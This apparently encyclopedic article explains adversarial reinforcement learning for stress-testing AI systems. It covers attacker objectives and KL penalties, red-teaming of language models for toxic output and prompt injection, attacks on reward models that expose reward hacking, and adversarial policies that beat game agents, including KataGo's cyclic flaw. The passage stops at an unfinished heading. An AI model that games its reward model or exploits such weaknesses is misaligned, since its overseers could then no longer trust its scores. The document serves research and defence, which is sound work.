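# Adversarial reinforcement learning for stress-testing AI models

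## How an attacker is trained, and how this differs from learning from human feedback

Adversarial reinforcement learning is a method of testing AI systems in which one system learns, by trial and error, to make another fail. The system that learns is the attacker (also called the adversary or red-team model), and the system under test is the target. The attacker sends the target an input. A judge, which may be a classifier, an ordinary program or another language model, decides whether the target's response counts as a failure, and the attacker receives a reward if it does. After many thousands of rounds, the attacker produces inputs on which the target fails far more often than on ordinary ones. Developers can use these failures to evaluate the target before releasing it, or train the target on them to make it more robust.

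What counts as a failure depends on the target's job. A game-playing program may lose to an opponent it should beat, and a chatbot may give help that it learned to refuse in safety training. The inputs that cause failures also vary, and they often arrive by a route that the writers of the ordinary tests didn't anticipate. In a game, the input is the opponent's moves. For software that steers a vehicle, it can be noise in the sensor readings. A language model may receive it in a single message, gradually over a long conversation, in the output of a tool such as a web search, or as an image. Testers therefore need a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may see and change and what counts as success. An attacker that writes the user's whole message tests something different from one that controls a single line of a retrieved web page, even when the target is the same.

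### Why ordinary testing misses rare failures

The usual way to test a learned system is to draw inputs at random from the situations it will face and count how often it fails. When failures are rare, this takes a very large number of trials. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives 1/ε as the minimum number of trials needed to be confident that the failure rate is below ε. Its example is a self-driving car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, so the company would have to drive at least that far to learn whether the car was worth deploying. Even that minimum is optimistic, because a system whose failure rate is exactly ε gets through 1/ε trials without failing about 37% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes three times as many trials.

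With language models, the gap between testing and use is even wider. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but it will occur about a thousand times a day if the model processes a billion. Each query has some probability of producing the bad behaviour, and Jones and colleagues also found that a small number of queries with the highest probabilities often account for much of the risk. This makes it worthwhile to search for those queries. If every query were equally likely to cause a failure, searching would work no better than choosing queries at random.

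Jones and colleagues extrapolate from this pattern. They used 900 queries to forecast how bad the worst query among 90,000 would be, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the truth. A developer can use such a forecast to estimate how bad the worst query is likely to be, but has to search to find the query itself. In one experiment, Uesato and colleagues searched for failures in a simulated humanoid figure that had learned to stay on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The researchers fitted a neural network to predict from the starting posture whether the figure would fall, then ran the simulation only from postures with a high predicted risk. In the median case, they found a fall after 33 episodes. Across the agents they tested, the search needed about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing on this task,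 and 198 times fewer in a driving simulator.

Uesato and colleagues' search trains a predictor of failure rather than an attacking policy, so it is related to the methods described here but is not one of them. It faced a difficulty that all these methods share, which is that a robust target produces almost no failures to learn from. They got around this by training the predictor on data from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, assuming that these had failed in related ways.

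### Policies, rewards and policy gradients

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. Here it is usually a neural network that takes the current situation and assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model, the action is the next word or fragment of a word, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its parts. A reward is a number that scores the outcome. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to raise the average reward. Unlike supervised learning, it gives the network no correct answer to copy, only a score for what the network produced.

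Most of the attackers in this field learn by policy gradients. Let π(x) be the probability that the policy produces the text x, and r(x) the reward for it. The method rests on an identity:

∇ E[r(x)] = E[ r(x) · ∇ log π(x) ]

The trainer needs the quantity on the left, which is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises the expected reward fastest. The trainer can estimate the right side from samples, because ∇ log π(x) is the direction that makes x more probable. The trainer therefore samples some texts, scores them, and shifts the parameters to make each text more likely in proportion to its score. Ronald Williams published this algorithm in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

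Modern versions first subtract a baseline from each reward, so that texts that score better than usual become more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose an attacker writes four prompts and only the third makes the target fail, giving rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0. A variant called RLOO compares each reward with the mean of the other three, so the successful prompt gets +1 and each of the others gets −⅓. GRPO, another common variant, subtracts the whole group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. PPO, the oldest of the three, also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities.

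The identity contains no derivative of the target or of the judge. Trainers can therefore train an attacker against a closed system that they reach only through an ordinary interface. The method also works on text, which, unlike the pixels of an image, cannot change by small steps. But it depends on differences between scores. If all four prompts fail, all four rewards equal the baseline and the attacker learns nothing from the batch. Trainers address this by having the judge give graded scores instead of a pass or fail, or by starting with a weaker target.

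### The attacker's loop and its objective

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) describe the standard training loop for language models in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. Each round starts from a seed text, which in one experiment was the opening of a film review. The attacker adds a few words to the seed, and the combined text is the test input. The target, which is frozen (training does not update it), continues the text. A hate speech classifier scores the continuation for toxicity, and PPO uses that score to update the attacker.

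The attacker does not maximise this score alone. Its objective is

maximise over π:  E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

where r(x) is the judged failure that the input x brings about and π0 is a reference policy, normally the pretrained language model from which the attacker started. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π0), is the average of log(π(x)/π0(x)) over the attacker's own inputs. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the attacker puts weight on texts that the reference model would seldom write. The number β is the price of each unit of divergence. Hong and colleagues give the usual reason for the penalty, which is to keep the prompts close to natural language and away from gibberish.

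The penalty also changes what the best possible attacker looks like. Without it, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe, the optimal policy puts all its probability on whichever text has the highest reward, and does so even if the reward is flawless and the search perfect. With the penalty, the optimum spreads out. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short proof. Add a multiplier λ to enforce the rule that probabilities sum to one, differentiate the objective with respect to π(x), and set the result to zero:

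r(x) − β · (log(π(x)/π0(x)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(x) gives

π*(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

The best attacker is thus the reference policy with each input's probability reweighted by a factor that grows exponentially with that input's reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

### A worked example

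For example, a chatbot might fail with probability 0.001 on short questions, 0.01 on long conversations, and 0.3 on questions with a document pasted in. The reference policy produces these three kinds of input with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The chatbot's expected failure rate on inputs from the reference policy is then 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.0048, or 0.48%.

For an attacker that reaches the optimum with β = 0.1, the factor exp(r/β) is 1.010 for short questions, 1.105 for long conversations and 20.09 for pasted documents. Multiplying these factors by the reference probabilities gives 0.909, 0.099 and 0.201. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.209, turns them into probabilities again. At β = 0.05 the exponents double, and the factor for pasted documents rises to 403.

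| Kind of input | Target fails with probability | Reference policy | Attacker at β = 0.1 | Attacker at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.752 | 0.181 |
| Long conversation | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.082 | 0.022 |
| Question with pasted document | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.166 | 0.797 |
| **Expected failure** | | **0.48%** | **5.1%** | **24%** |

The target is the same in every column. Only the attacker's choice of inputs changes, so 24% does not estimate how often users would see a failure. A tester who knows both sets of probabilities can correct for this change with importance sampling, which weights each failure by the probability of its input type under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained attacker. Each pasted-document failure then counts as 0.01/0.797, or about one eightieth, of a failure, and the total returns to 0.48%. Uesato and colleagues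 used this method to estimate how often their agents failed. For a chatbot, it gives the failure rate under the reference model's prompts, which is the users' failure rate only if users write as that model does.

The penalty explains why the attacker at β = 0.1 still asks short questions so often. Pasting a document every time would earn a reward of 0.30, but the divergence would be log(1/0.01), about 4.6, giving a penalty of 0.46. At β = 0.05 the penalty for the same divergence is only 0.23, which leaves a net reward of 0.07, though the mixture in the table does slightly better, at 0.08. Long conversations cause ten times as many failures as short questions, yet their share falls from 9% to 2% as β shrinks, because pasting a document earns more reward. If this shift goes further, the attacker settles on one or a few kinds of attack, which is called collapse.

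The formula also limits what the search can find. If the reference policy gives an input zero probability, the optimal attacker does too, however much damage the input would do. An input that always makes the target fail, but that the reference would write only once in a trillion times, begins to become comparable in probability to ordinary inputs only when β falls below about 0.036. In practice, PPO and GRPO only approximate this optimum using finite samples, and an attacker that never happens to write a damaging prompt cannot learn to repeat it.

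### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made ChatGPT possible, uses nearly all the same methods as training an attacker. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps.

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, usually by having it imitate example answers.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model R to these choices, so that the difference between its scores for two answers predicts which of them a person would pick. The predicted probability that the answer y₁ beats y₂ is σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function; a difference of 2 corresponds to 88%. Fitting means making the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.
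3. The language model answers a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a policy-gradient method raises the expected score, minus β times the KL divergence from the model that came out of the first step.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert presents it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking an answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the two as one objective with one optimum, differing only in the source of the reward. The attacker's objective uses the same formula, so training an attacker differs from training a helpful assistant in what the developers put into that formula.

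| | RLHF | Training an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model that training updates | The assistant | The attacker; the target stays frozen unless the two train together |
| Source of the reward | A reward model that imitates human preferences | A judge's verdict on how the target behaved |
| Inputs | Prompts from a collection, which the model learns to answer | Inputs that the attacker composes; composing them is what it learns |
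| Meaning of a high reward | People would probably like this answer | The target failed, or the judge made a mistake |
| What the KL penalty protects | The fluency and good behaviour of the starting model, against errors in the reward model | Natural wording and some variety in the test inputs |

The difference in the inputs row is why RLHF cannot replace a stress test. RLHF improves a model's average score on the prompts that developers thought to collect, and does not reward finding a prompt on which the model does badly. Hong and colleagues' attacker got toxic text from a version of Meta's LLaMA2 that had been heavily tuned on human preferences to avoid producing it.

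Researchers disagree about the last row. In RLHF the reference is a model whose behaviour is already good, so staying near it is a form of insurance. An attacker's reference is usually a general-purpose model with no particular skill at attacking, and the best attacks may lie a long way from anything it would write. *PISmith* (2026), a system that trains an attacker against defences to prompt injection (text or images that try to make a model follow instructions in conflict with those of its user or developer), makes the point by splitting the penalty in two:

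KL(π ‖ π0) = −H(π) + H(π, π0)

Here H(π) is the entropy of the attacker's policy, which measures how varied its output is, and the cross-entropy H(π, π0) measures how improbable that output is under the reference. Lowering the divergence therefore helps the search by encouraging variety, but hinders it by pulling the attacker back towards the reference. PISmith keeps a bonus for entropy and drops the cross-entropy term. Hong and colleagues also found that a larger β made attacks more diverse but much less effective, but they kept the penalty and added separate rewards for variety.

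Whether to penalize unnatural prompts depends on the threat model. If the concern is what ordinary users may stumble upon, the penalty helps by keeping out prompts that no person would write. But a deliberate adversary can use gibberish, and a test limited to natural prose will miss those attacks.

### From finding failures to training on them

An input that makes the target fail is also a training example. Developers can attack a frozen target, collect the failures, retrain the target to handle them, and then start again with a fresh attacker. They can also let the two learn at the same time, an arrangement called co-training, or self-play when one model plays both roles or both sides learn together. The target is then a defender, and the two share a single objective with opposite signs:

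minimise over the defender, maximise over the attacker:  E[r(x)]

Here r(x) depends on both models, because the attacker chooses x and the defender's response determines whether x causes a failure. The formula omits the attacker's KL penalty for clarity, though training may still use it. The inner maximisation is the attacker's training as described so far. The outer minimisation trains the defender to do well against the best attacker, whereas ordinary training aims for good average performance over a fixed set of inputs. At an equilibrium, neither model could gain by changing alone, so no input the attacker could produce would cause failures more often than those it already used. In practice, training alternates small updates to the two models, and these updates are not guaranteed to converge.

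Suppose the defender in the worked example learns to handle pasted documents as well as it handles short questions, so that the failure probability on pasted documents drops from 0.3 to 0.001. Long conversations are now the weakest point, with a failure probability of 0.01. But if β stays at 0.05, the attacker at its new optimum chooses long conversations only about 11% of the time, against 9% for the reference policy, because the reward is too small to outweigh the penalty for moving further from that policy. It chooses them 90% of the time only when β falls to about 0.002. A β that suited a weak defender can therefore make a stronger one look safer than it is, and a trainer who holds β fixed may stop too early.

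Another fault of the bare objective is that a chatbot would be a perfect defender under it if it refused every request, because the judge would never count a refusal as a failure. Developers therefore also have to reward the defender for being useful. *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against a collection of defenders that earned reward both for resisting the attack and for completing the task they had begun.

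### When the reward model is the target

Both kinds of training can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy pushed hard towards a high score earns it through a flaw in the judge or the rules instead of by doing what the reward was meant to measure. Reward models are prone to such flaws because they learn from a limited set of noisy human choices. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. The KL penalty helps by keeping the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. An attacker can hack its judge too, but its hacks are false alarms, which a person can catch by reading the transcripts, whereas a policy that hacks its reward model during RLHF becomes a worse assistant even as its score improves.

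An RLHF policy that exploits its reward model has in effect run an unintended adversarial search against it. Several groups now run this search deliberately, before the policy finds the exploits. They use an attacker that writes bad answers the reward model scores highly.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to find bad answers that a target reward model scores highly. Adv-RM uses a second reward model to recognise bad answers without asking a person each time. If the target scores an answer above the average for an ordinary model's answers to that prompt, the attacker's reward is the target's score minus a multiple of the second model's score. Otherwise, the reward is lower than any the attacker could get by exceeding that average. Adv-RM then uses the RLOO algorithm to train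 the attacker towards answers that the target rates highly and the second model rates very poorly. The method works because disagreement between two reward models is a much better guide to quality on the attacker's answers, which are far stranger than ordinary ones. The correlation between disagreement and a trusted score was −0.70 on the attacker's answers and −0.05 on ordinary answers.

Bukharin and colleagues tried Adv-RM on three leading reward models. Human annotators marked the better answer in 50 pairs for each method, and an attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred the worse one. The success rates were 100% against Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% against Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% against its Nemotron 340B. The attacks exposed crude flaws. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron 70B rewarded long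 answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron 340B rewarded text without punctuation. For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary RLHF for three times as long as was useful and treated the results as attacks. These succeeded in only 18% to 24% of pairs, so accidental hacking uncovers a small part of what a deliberate search can find. The figures depend heavily on the judge. For Llama-Nemotron 70B, the success rate was 71% with DeepSeek-R1 as judge and 24% with Llama 405B, and the researchers suspect that the bad answers also fool the language models acting as judges.

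To repair the reward model, they added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the human preference data, each as the rejected answer in a pair, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. RLHF with the repaired model improved the policy for two to three times as many steps before quality fell, but the best quality was only slightly higher. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. The attacker earns no reward for a bad answer that both reward models score highly, so it does not learn to find such answers.

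REFORM, introduced in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), steers a language model as it writes instead of training an attacker by reinforcement learning. To find good answers that the reward model undervalues, it takes a model whose answers match human preferences and, from that model's most probable next words, picks one that lowers the reward. Because every word is one the model was likely to choose, the finished answer should still be good. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM runs the same procedure in reverse on a model with the opposite preferences. It then adds corrected pairs to the training data, working from only the most influential 5% of the original examples. On average, the repaired reward models withstood padding, repetition and misspelling better, but they did slightly worse on capitalised words, and their accuracy on unaltered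 pairs fell by one or two percentage points (from 68.8% to 67.0% on one dataset). This kind of steering takes little compute, but it stays close to what the underlying model would have written anyway. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can drift much further, as can Adv-RM's attacker.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, attack the reward model and the assistant together. They argue that the dangerous case is a joint failure, in which the assistant gives a harmful answer and the reward model scores it highly, because further RLHF would then strengthen the behaviour. The attacker in ARES is a language model that assembles prompts from four ingredients: a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. For each prompt it also writes one harmful and one safe answer, to test the reward model separately. The attacker is not trained by reinforcement learning, and its network never changes.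 Instead, ARES keeps a table of weights for the ingredients and raises a weight by up to 40% when a prompt that uses the ingredient succeeds. This is learning from reward in a loose sense, and it helps. Safety on the HarmBench test set reached 95% with these adaptive weights and 88% with uniform ones.

ARES does not use reinforcement learning until the repair stage. Liang and colleagues first retrain the reward model on the errors they have found, then use it to train the assistant. In the opposite order, training on the flawed scores would keep reinforcing the behaviour that the repair is meant to remove. Their assistant was small, with 1.7 billion parameters. The search exposed a weakness in 63.5% of its attempts before the repair and in 4.3% in a second round afterwards, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10%. The steep drop to 4.3% was measured only on single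 messages built from one list of ingredients, presumably much the same list that had supplied the training data for the repair. Liang and colleagues say that ARES does not cover long conversations, images or the use of tools.

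## Game-playing agents beaten by strange opponents

The rules of a game determine who wins, so a tester doesn't need a reward model or a language model to judge whether the target failed. Researchers therefore tried adversarial reinforcement learning on games and simulated robots several years before they tried it on language models. In the first experiments, the attacker helped a robot to learn. Later attackers tested finished programs, and one regularly beat a Go program far stronger than any human, although the attacker itself plays badly.

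### Pushing a robot while it learns

Developers often train robots in simulators because real trials are slow, expensive and dangerous, but a simulator's masses and friction never quite match the real ones, and nobody can list every mismatch in advance. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treated each mismatch as an extra force. For example, a floor with more friction than expected acts on a robot like a push against its direction of motion. A policy that withstands well-chosen pushes should then cope with many unforeseen mismatches.

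The attacker supplies the pushes. At every step, the defender moves the robot's joints and the attacker applies forces at points the researchers chose beforehand, such as the feet. The defender earns a reward r for doing its task and the attacker earns −r, which gives the min-max objective described earlier. Training alternates between the two:

1. Hold the attacker fixed and update the defender for a set number of rounds, using a policy-gradient method called TRPO.
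2. Hold the defender fixed and update the attacker in the same way.
3. Go back to the first step.

If the attacker never changed, the defender could overfit to its particular pushes. An attacker that applies no force reduces the method to ordinary reinforcement learning, while one that applies too much can stop the defender from ever succeeding.

Pinto and colleagues tried the method on five simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and walking on two legs, and trained 50 policies for each. The defenders performed better than ordinary policies when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground, and when they trained a new attacker against the finished policy. Even with nothing pushing it, the best defender scored higher on two tasks, by 5,444 to 5,093 for a running figure called HalfCheetah and by 5,854 to 5,418 for the two-legged walker. Scores on the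 other three tasks were almost the same.

The ordinary policies had trained without any pushes, so these results don't show whether a learned attacker is better than random pushing. The new attackers also resembled those from training, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of attack.

### How a frozen opponent simplifies the problem

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used a more realistic attacker, which controls another player in the same simulated arena and can affect the target only through that player's movements. The targets were neural networks that other researchers had trained by self-play. In the contest You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In the two sumo contests, one for humanoids and one for four-legged "ants", each player tries to stay up longer than its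 opponent.

In a two-player game, what happens next depends on the current state s, the attacker's action a and the target's action b. If both players are learning, the attacker's best strategy keeps changing, because the target's behaviour does. A frozen target, however, always draws its action from the same distribution π_T(b | s). The probability of reaching state s′ after the attacker's action a is therefore

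P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_T(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

with an integral instead of the sum when the actions are continuous. The left side mentions only the attacker's action, and it stays the same throughout training. For the attacker, the target has become part of the environment, like the floor or gravity. This leaves an ordinary single-agent problem, which PPO can handle without knowing π_T. Gleave and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

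Each attacker trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as its target. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker's only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, the attacker also won without standing. Falling loses a sumo match at once, so the humanoid attacker in that game learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other targets the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

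Odd behaviour alone did not win most of these contests. Opponents that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, though they won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend. The attack did poorly against the ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a target is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of what the target observes. An ant observes 15 numbers for its opponent's joint positions, while a humanoid observes 24. The ants' four legs presumably also make them harder to topple.

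### The masking test

A blocker lying on the ground might win by getting in the runner's way, or because seeing it disrupts the runner's policy. To find out which, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observations of its opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position. They then tested the same blockers against this "masked" runner.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
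|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

Seeing the opponent helped the runner against an ordinary blocker but hurt it badly against the attacker. Hiding the attacker from the runner would not have helped if the attacker had been physically blocking the way. It did help, so the attacker was winning through what the runner observed.

The test doesn't show that masking is a good defence, because the masked runner lost most of its games against the ordinary blocker, and the attacker it beat had trained against a runner that could see its opponent.

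Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the target network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce, during games against a normal opponent. Under this model, the attacker caused the least probable activations of any opponent. Random movement caused activations almost as improbable but rarely won outside Kick and Defend, so unfamiliar input alone can't explain the attacker's wins. The attacker had also learned which unfamiliar inputs make the target fail.

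Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the attacker lost its ability to play normal opponents, so the researchers also trained a second runner against both. This second runner lost 57% of its games to the ordinary blocker, up from 48% before retraining. New attackers then beat both runners at least as often as the first attacker had beaten the original, but with a different method, lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues found this encouraging because the runners no longer fell over without being touched. They thought that training against many more attackers might protect against a wider range of attacks.

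### The attack on KataGo

The simulated athletes were far less capable than people, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses it to look ahead. The amount of search before each move is measured in visits. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans.

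An important part of the threat model is what an attacker can learn about its target's internal workings. Gleave and colleagues' attacker had black-box access, so it saw only the target's actions. An attacker with white-box access can read the network's weights and activations and calculate directly how a change in the input would change the output. Wang and colleagues gave their attacker what they call grey-box access, which let it run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights.

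The attacker used this access to plan ahead. A normal Go program assumes that its opponent will choose moves as it would itself. Wang and colleagues' attacker instead took the opponent's likely replies from KataGo's network. This takes little compute but ignores KataGo's search. A slower version also reproduces the search. With the faster version, one attacker trained only against KataGo without search won 15% of games against KataGo with eight visits. With the slower version, it won 88%.

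The attacker began with a random network and learned only from its own moves, since copying KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. It first played against an early, weak version of KataGo so that it would have some wins to learn from. As it improved, it faced stronger versions, and then opponents that used more search. It also learned to predict things such as who would own each point on the board, so it could learn even from lost games.

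Training the first attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a hand-written rule against early passing.

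Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the patched KataGo, and it found a more serious flaw. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's network misjudges these rings so badly that it typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic attack" took 2,223 GPU-days to learn, about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It also worked without the patch:

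| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by a dozen percentage points. More search clearly helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker used only 600 visits, and giving it more visits did not help.

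The same attacker loses to amateurs. It was rewarded only for beating KataGo, so it never had to learn to play Go well. It also plans its moves as if its opponent will reply as KataGo would, but amateurs play differently. It does poorly against other strong programs too, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

People could apply the idea more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine beat a leading KataGo bot on a public Go server in 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, the project's collection of game records. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Access to KataGo's network helped the team discover the weakness, but a person could exploit it without that access.

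The researchers used white-box access only to study the flaw afterwards. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The network's activations were similar up to its 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Training KataGo against the attack changed the same channels.

### Defences against newly trained attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker could not win any of 50 games against a new version playing with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute used for its original training. It won 47% of games when the new version used 4,096 visits, and 17.5% when it used 100,000. Testing the defence only against the original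 attacker would have missed this remaining weakness.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each defended program. The cyclic attack worked against all three defences.

| Defence | Old attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, KataGo of December 2023 | Original attacker never wins | 91% at 512 visits; another attacker wins 65% at 4,096 |
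| The same defence with more positions, KataGo of May 2024 | | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | Defender beats all earlier attackers | 81% at 512 visits; another attacker wins 42% at 65,536 |
| A transformer instead of a convolutional network | Original attacker wins 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The 91% result came from a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Training this attacker took only 6% as much compute as training KataGo. KataGo's developer added examples of the new attacks to the training positions in February 2024, but Tseng and colleagues found another cyclic attack that beat the version released in May.

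The second defence alternated between training the attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. It quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time, but never learned a general defence against cyclic attacks. To a human player, the later attacks look much like the earlier ones and are no harder to stop.

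This experiment also shows how a failed attack can make a defender look safer than it is. One new attacker won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help it. The attacker from the ninth round, however, won 42% of games when the defender used sixteen times as much search. A tester who had seen only the first result might have wrongly concluded that a moderate amount of search made the defender safe. Similarly, the fifth, sixth and eighth defenders seemed fairly robust against the attackers trained to beat them, but the ninth attacker beat them too.

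In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent could get against it than that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. A trained attacker's results give only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker may exist.

The third defence tested a theory about the cause of the flaw. KataGo and probably all the other programs that lost to cyclic attacks use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at roughly the level of top human players but still lost 78% of games to a new cyclic attacker, so convolution is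 probably not the cause. They now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its mistakes.

Two possible defences are training against a varied population of opponents and using methods designed to approach an equilibrium. Newer work on other games gives some support to both. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the second approach to Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and reports that new attackers earned about 1.0 unit per round against a version with little training, but only about 0.25 against later versions. The attackers used a fairly simple learning method, so stronger ones might have earned more.

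*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests population methods in another two-player game. Policies trained against many opponents were mostly harder to exploit than one trained by ordinary PPO, but a new attacker eventually beat each of them in more than half of its games. *GPT-Red* applies a similar idea to language models by using a collection of defenders.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which finds weaknesses without training an attacker by searching directly for a varied set of game situations in which a policy does badly. This is faster than training one and works with any kind of agent, but it may find situations that no opponent could bring about.

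### Does strength in normal play protect against the worst case?

There are good reasons to expect stronger agents to be harder to exploit. A perfect player has no weaknesses to exploit, and certain idealised forms of self-play provably converge to perfect play. Wang and colleagues also cite an argument that in real games such as Go, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer as players become more skilled. Solly became harder to exploit as it trained, and KataGo lost less often when it searched more.

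But KataGo clearly combines great strength with a severe weakness. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, as the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. In the deciding game, they mostly competed for territory and avoided major fights. Pelrine, by contrast, had given a KataGo bot nine stones and still won. The versions and playing conditions differed, but such a large difference in handicap makes sense only if Pelrine was exploiting a specific flaw.

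A program's playing strength is an average over the opponents it normally meets. If large rings almost never appear in those games, misjudging them barely lowers the program's strength, and it can keep improving without fixing the mistake. Training also doesn't remove weaknesses in a fixed order. Wang and colleagues found that attacks that worked on the newest KataGo worked poorly on a much earlier version, and vice versa. Years of use by professionals and enthusiasts had not revealed the cyclic attack.

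Tseng and colleagues therefore measure robustness separately from playing strength. They test how much compute it takes to train a successful attacker, whether extra search lets the target recover, and whether the target makes losing mistakes that a human would avoid. Their defences increased the compute needed for a successful attack, but none of the defended programs matched a human's ability to avoid simple blunders.

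Go should be one of the easier settings for achieving robustness, because the attacker has few legal moves, the winner is clear, and defending well does not conflict with playing well. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Defending against any one known attack took little compute, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But finding those attacks is difficult. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers used 18 times as much compute as the defenders.

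## Finding the likeliest route to a crash: aircraft and self-driving cars

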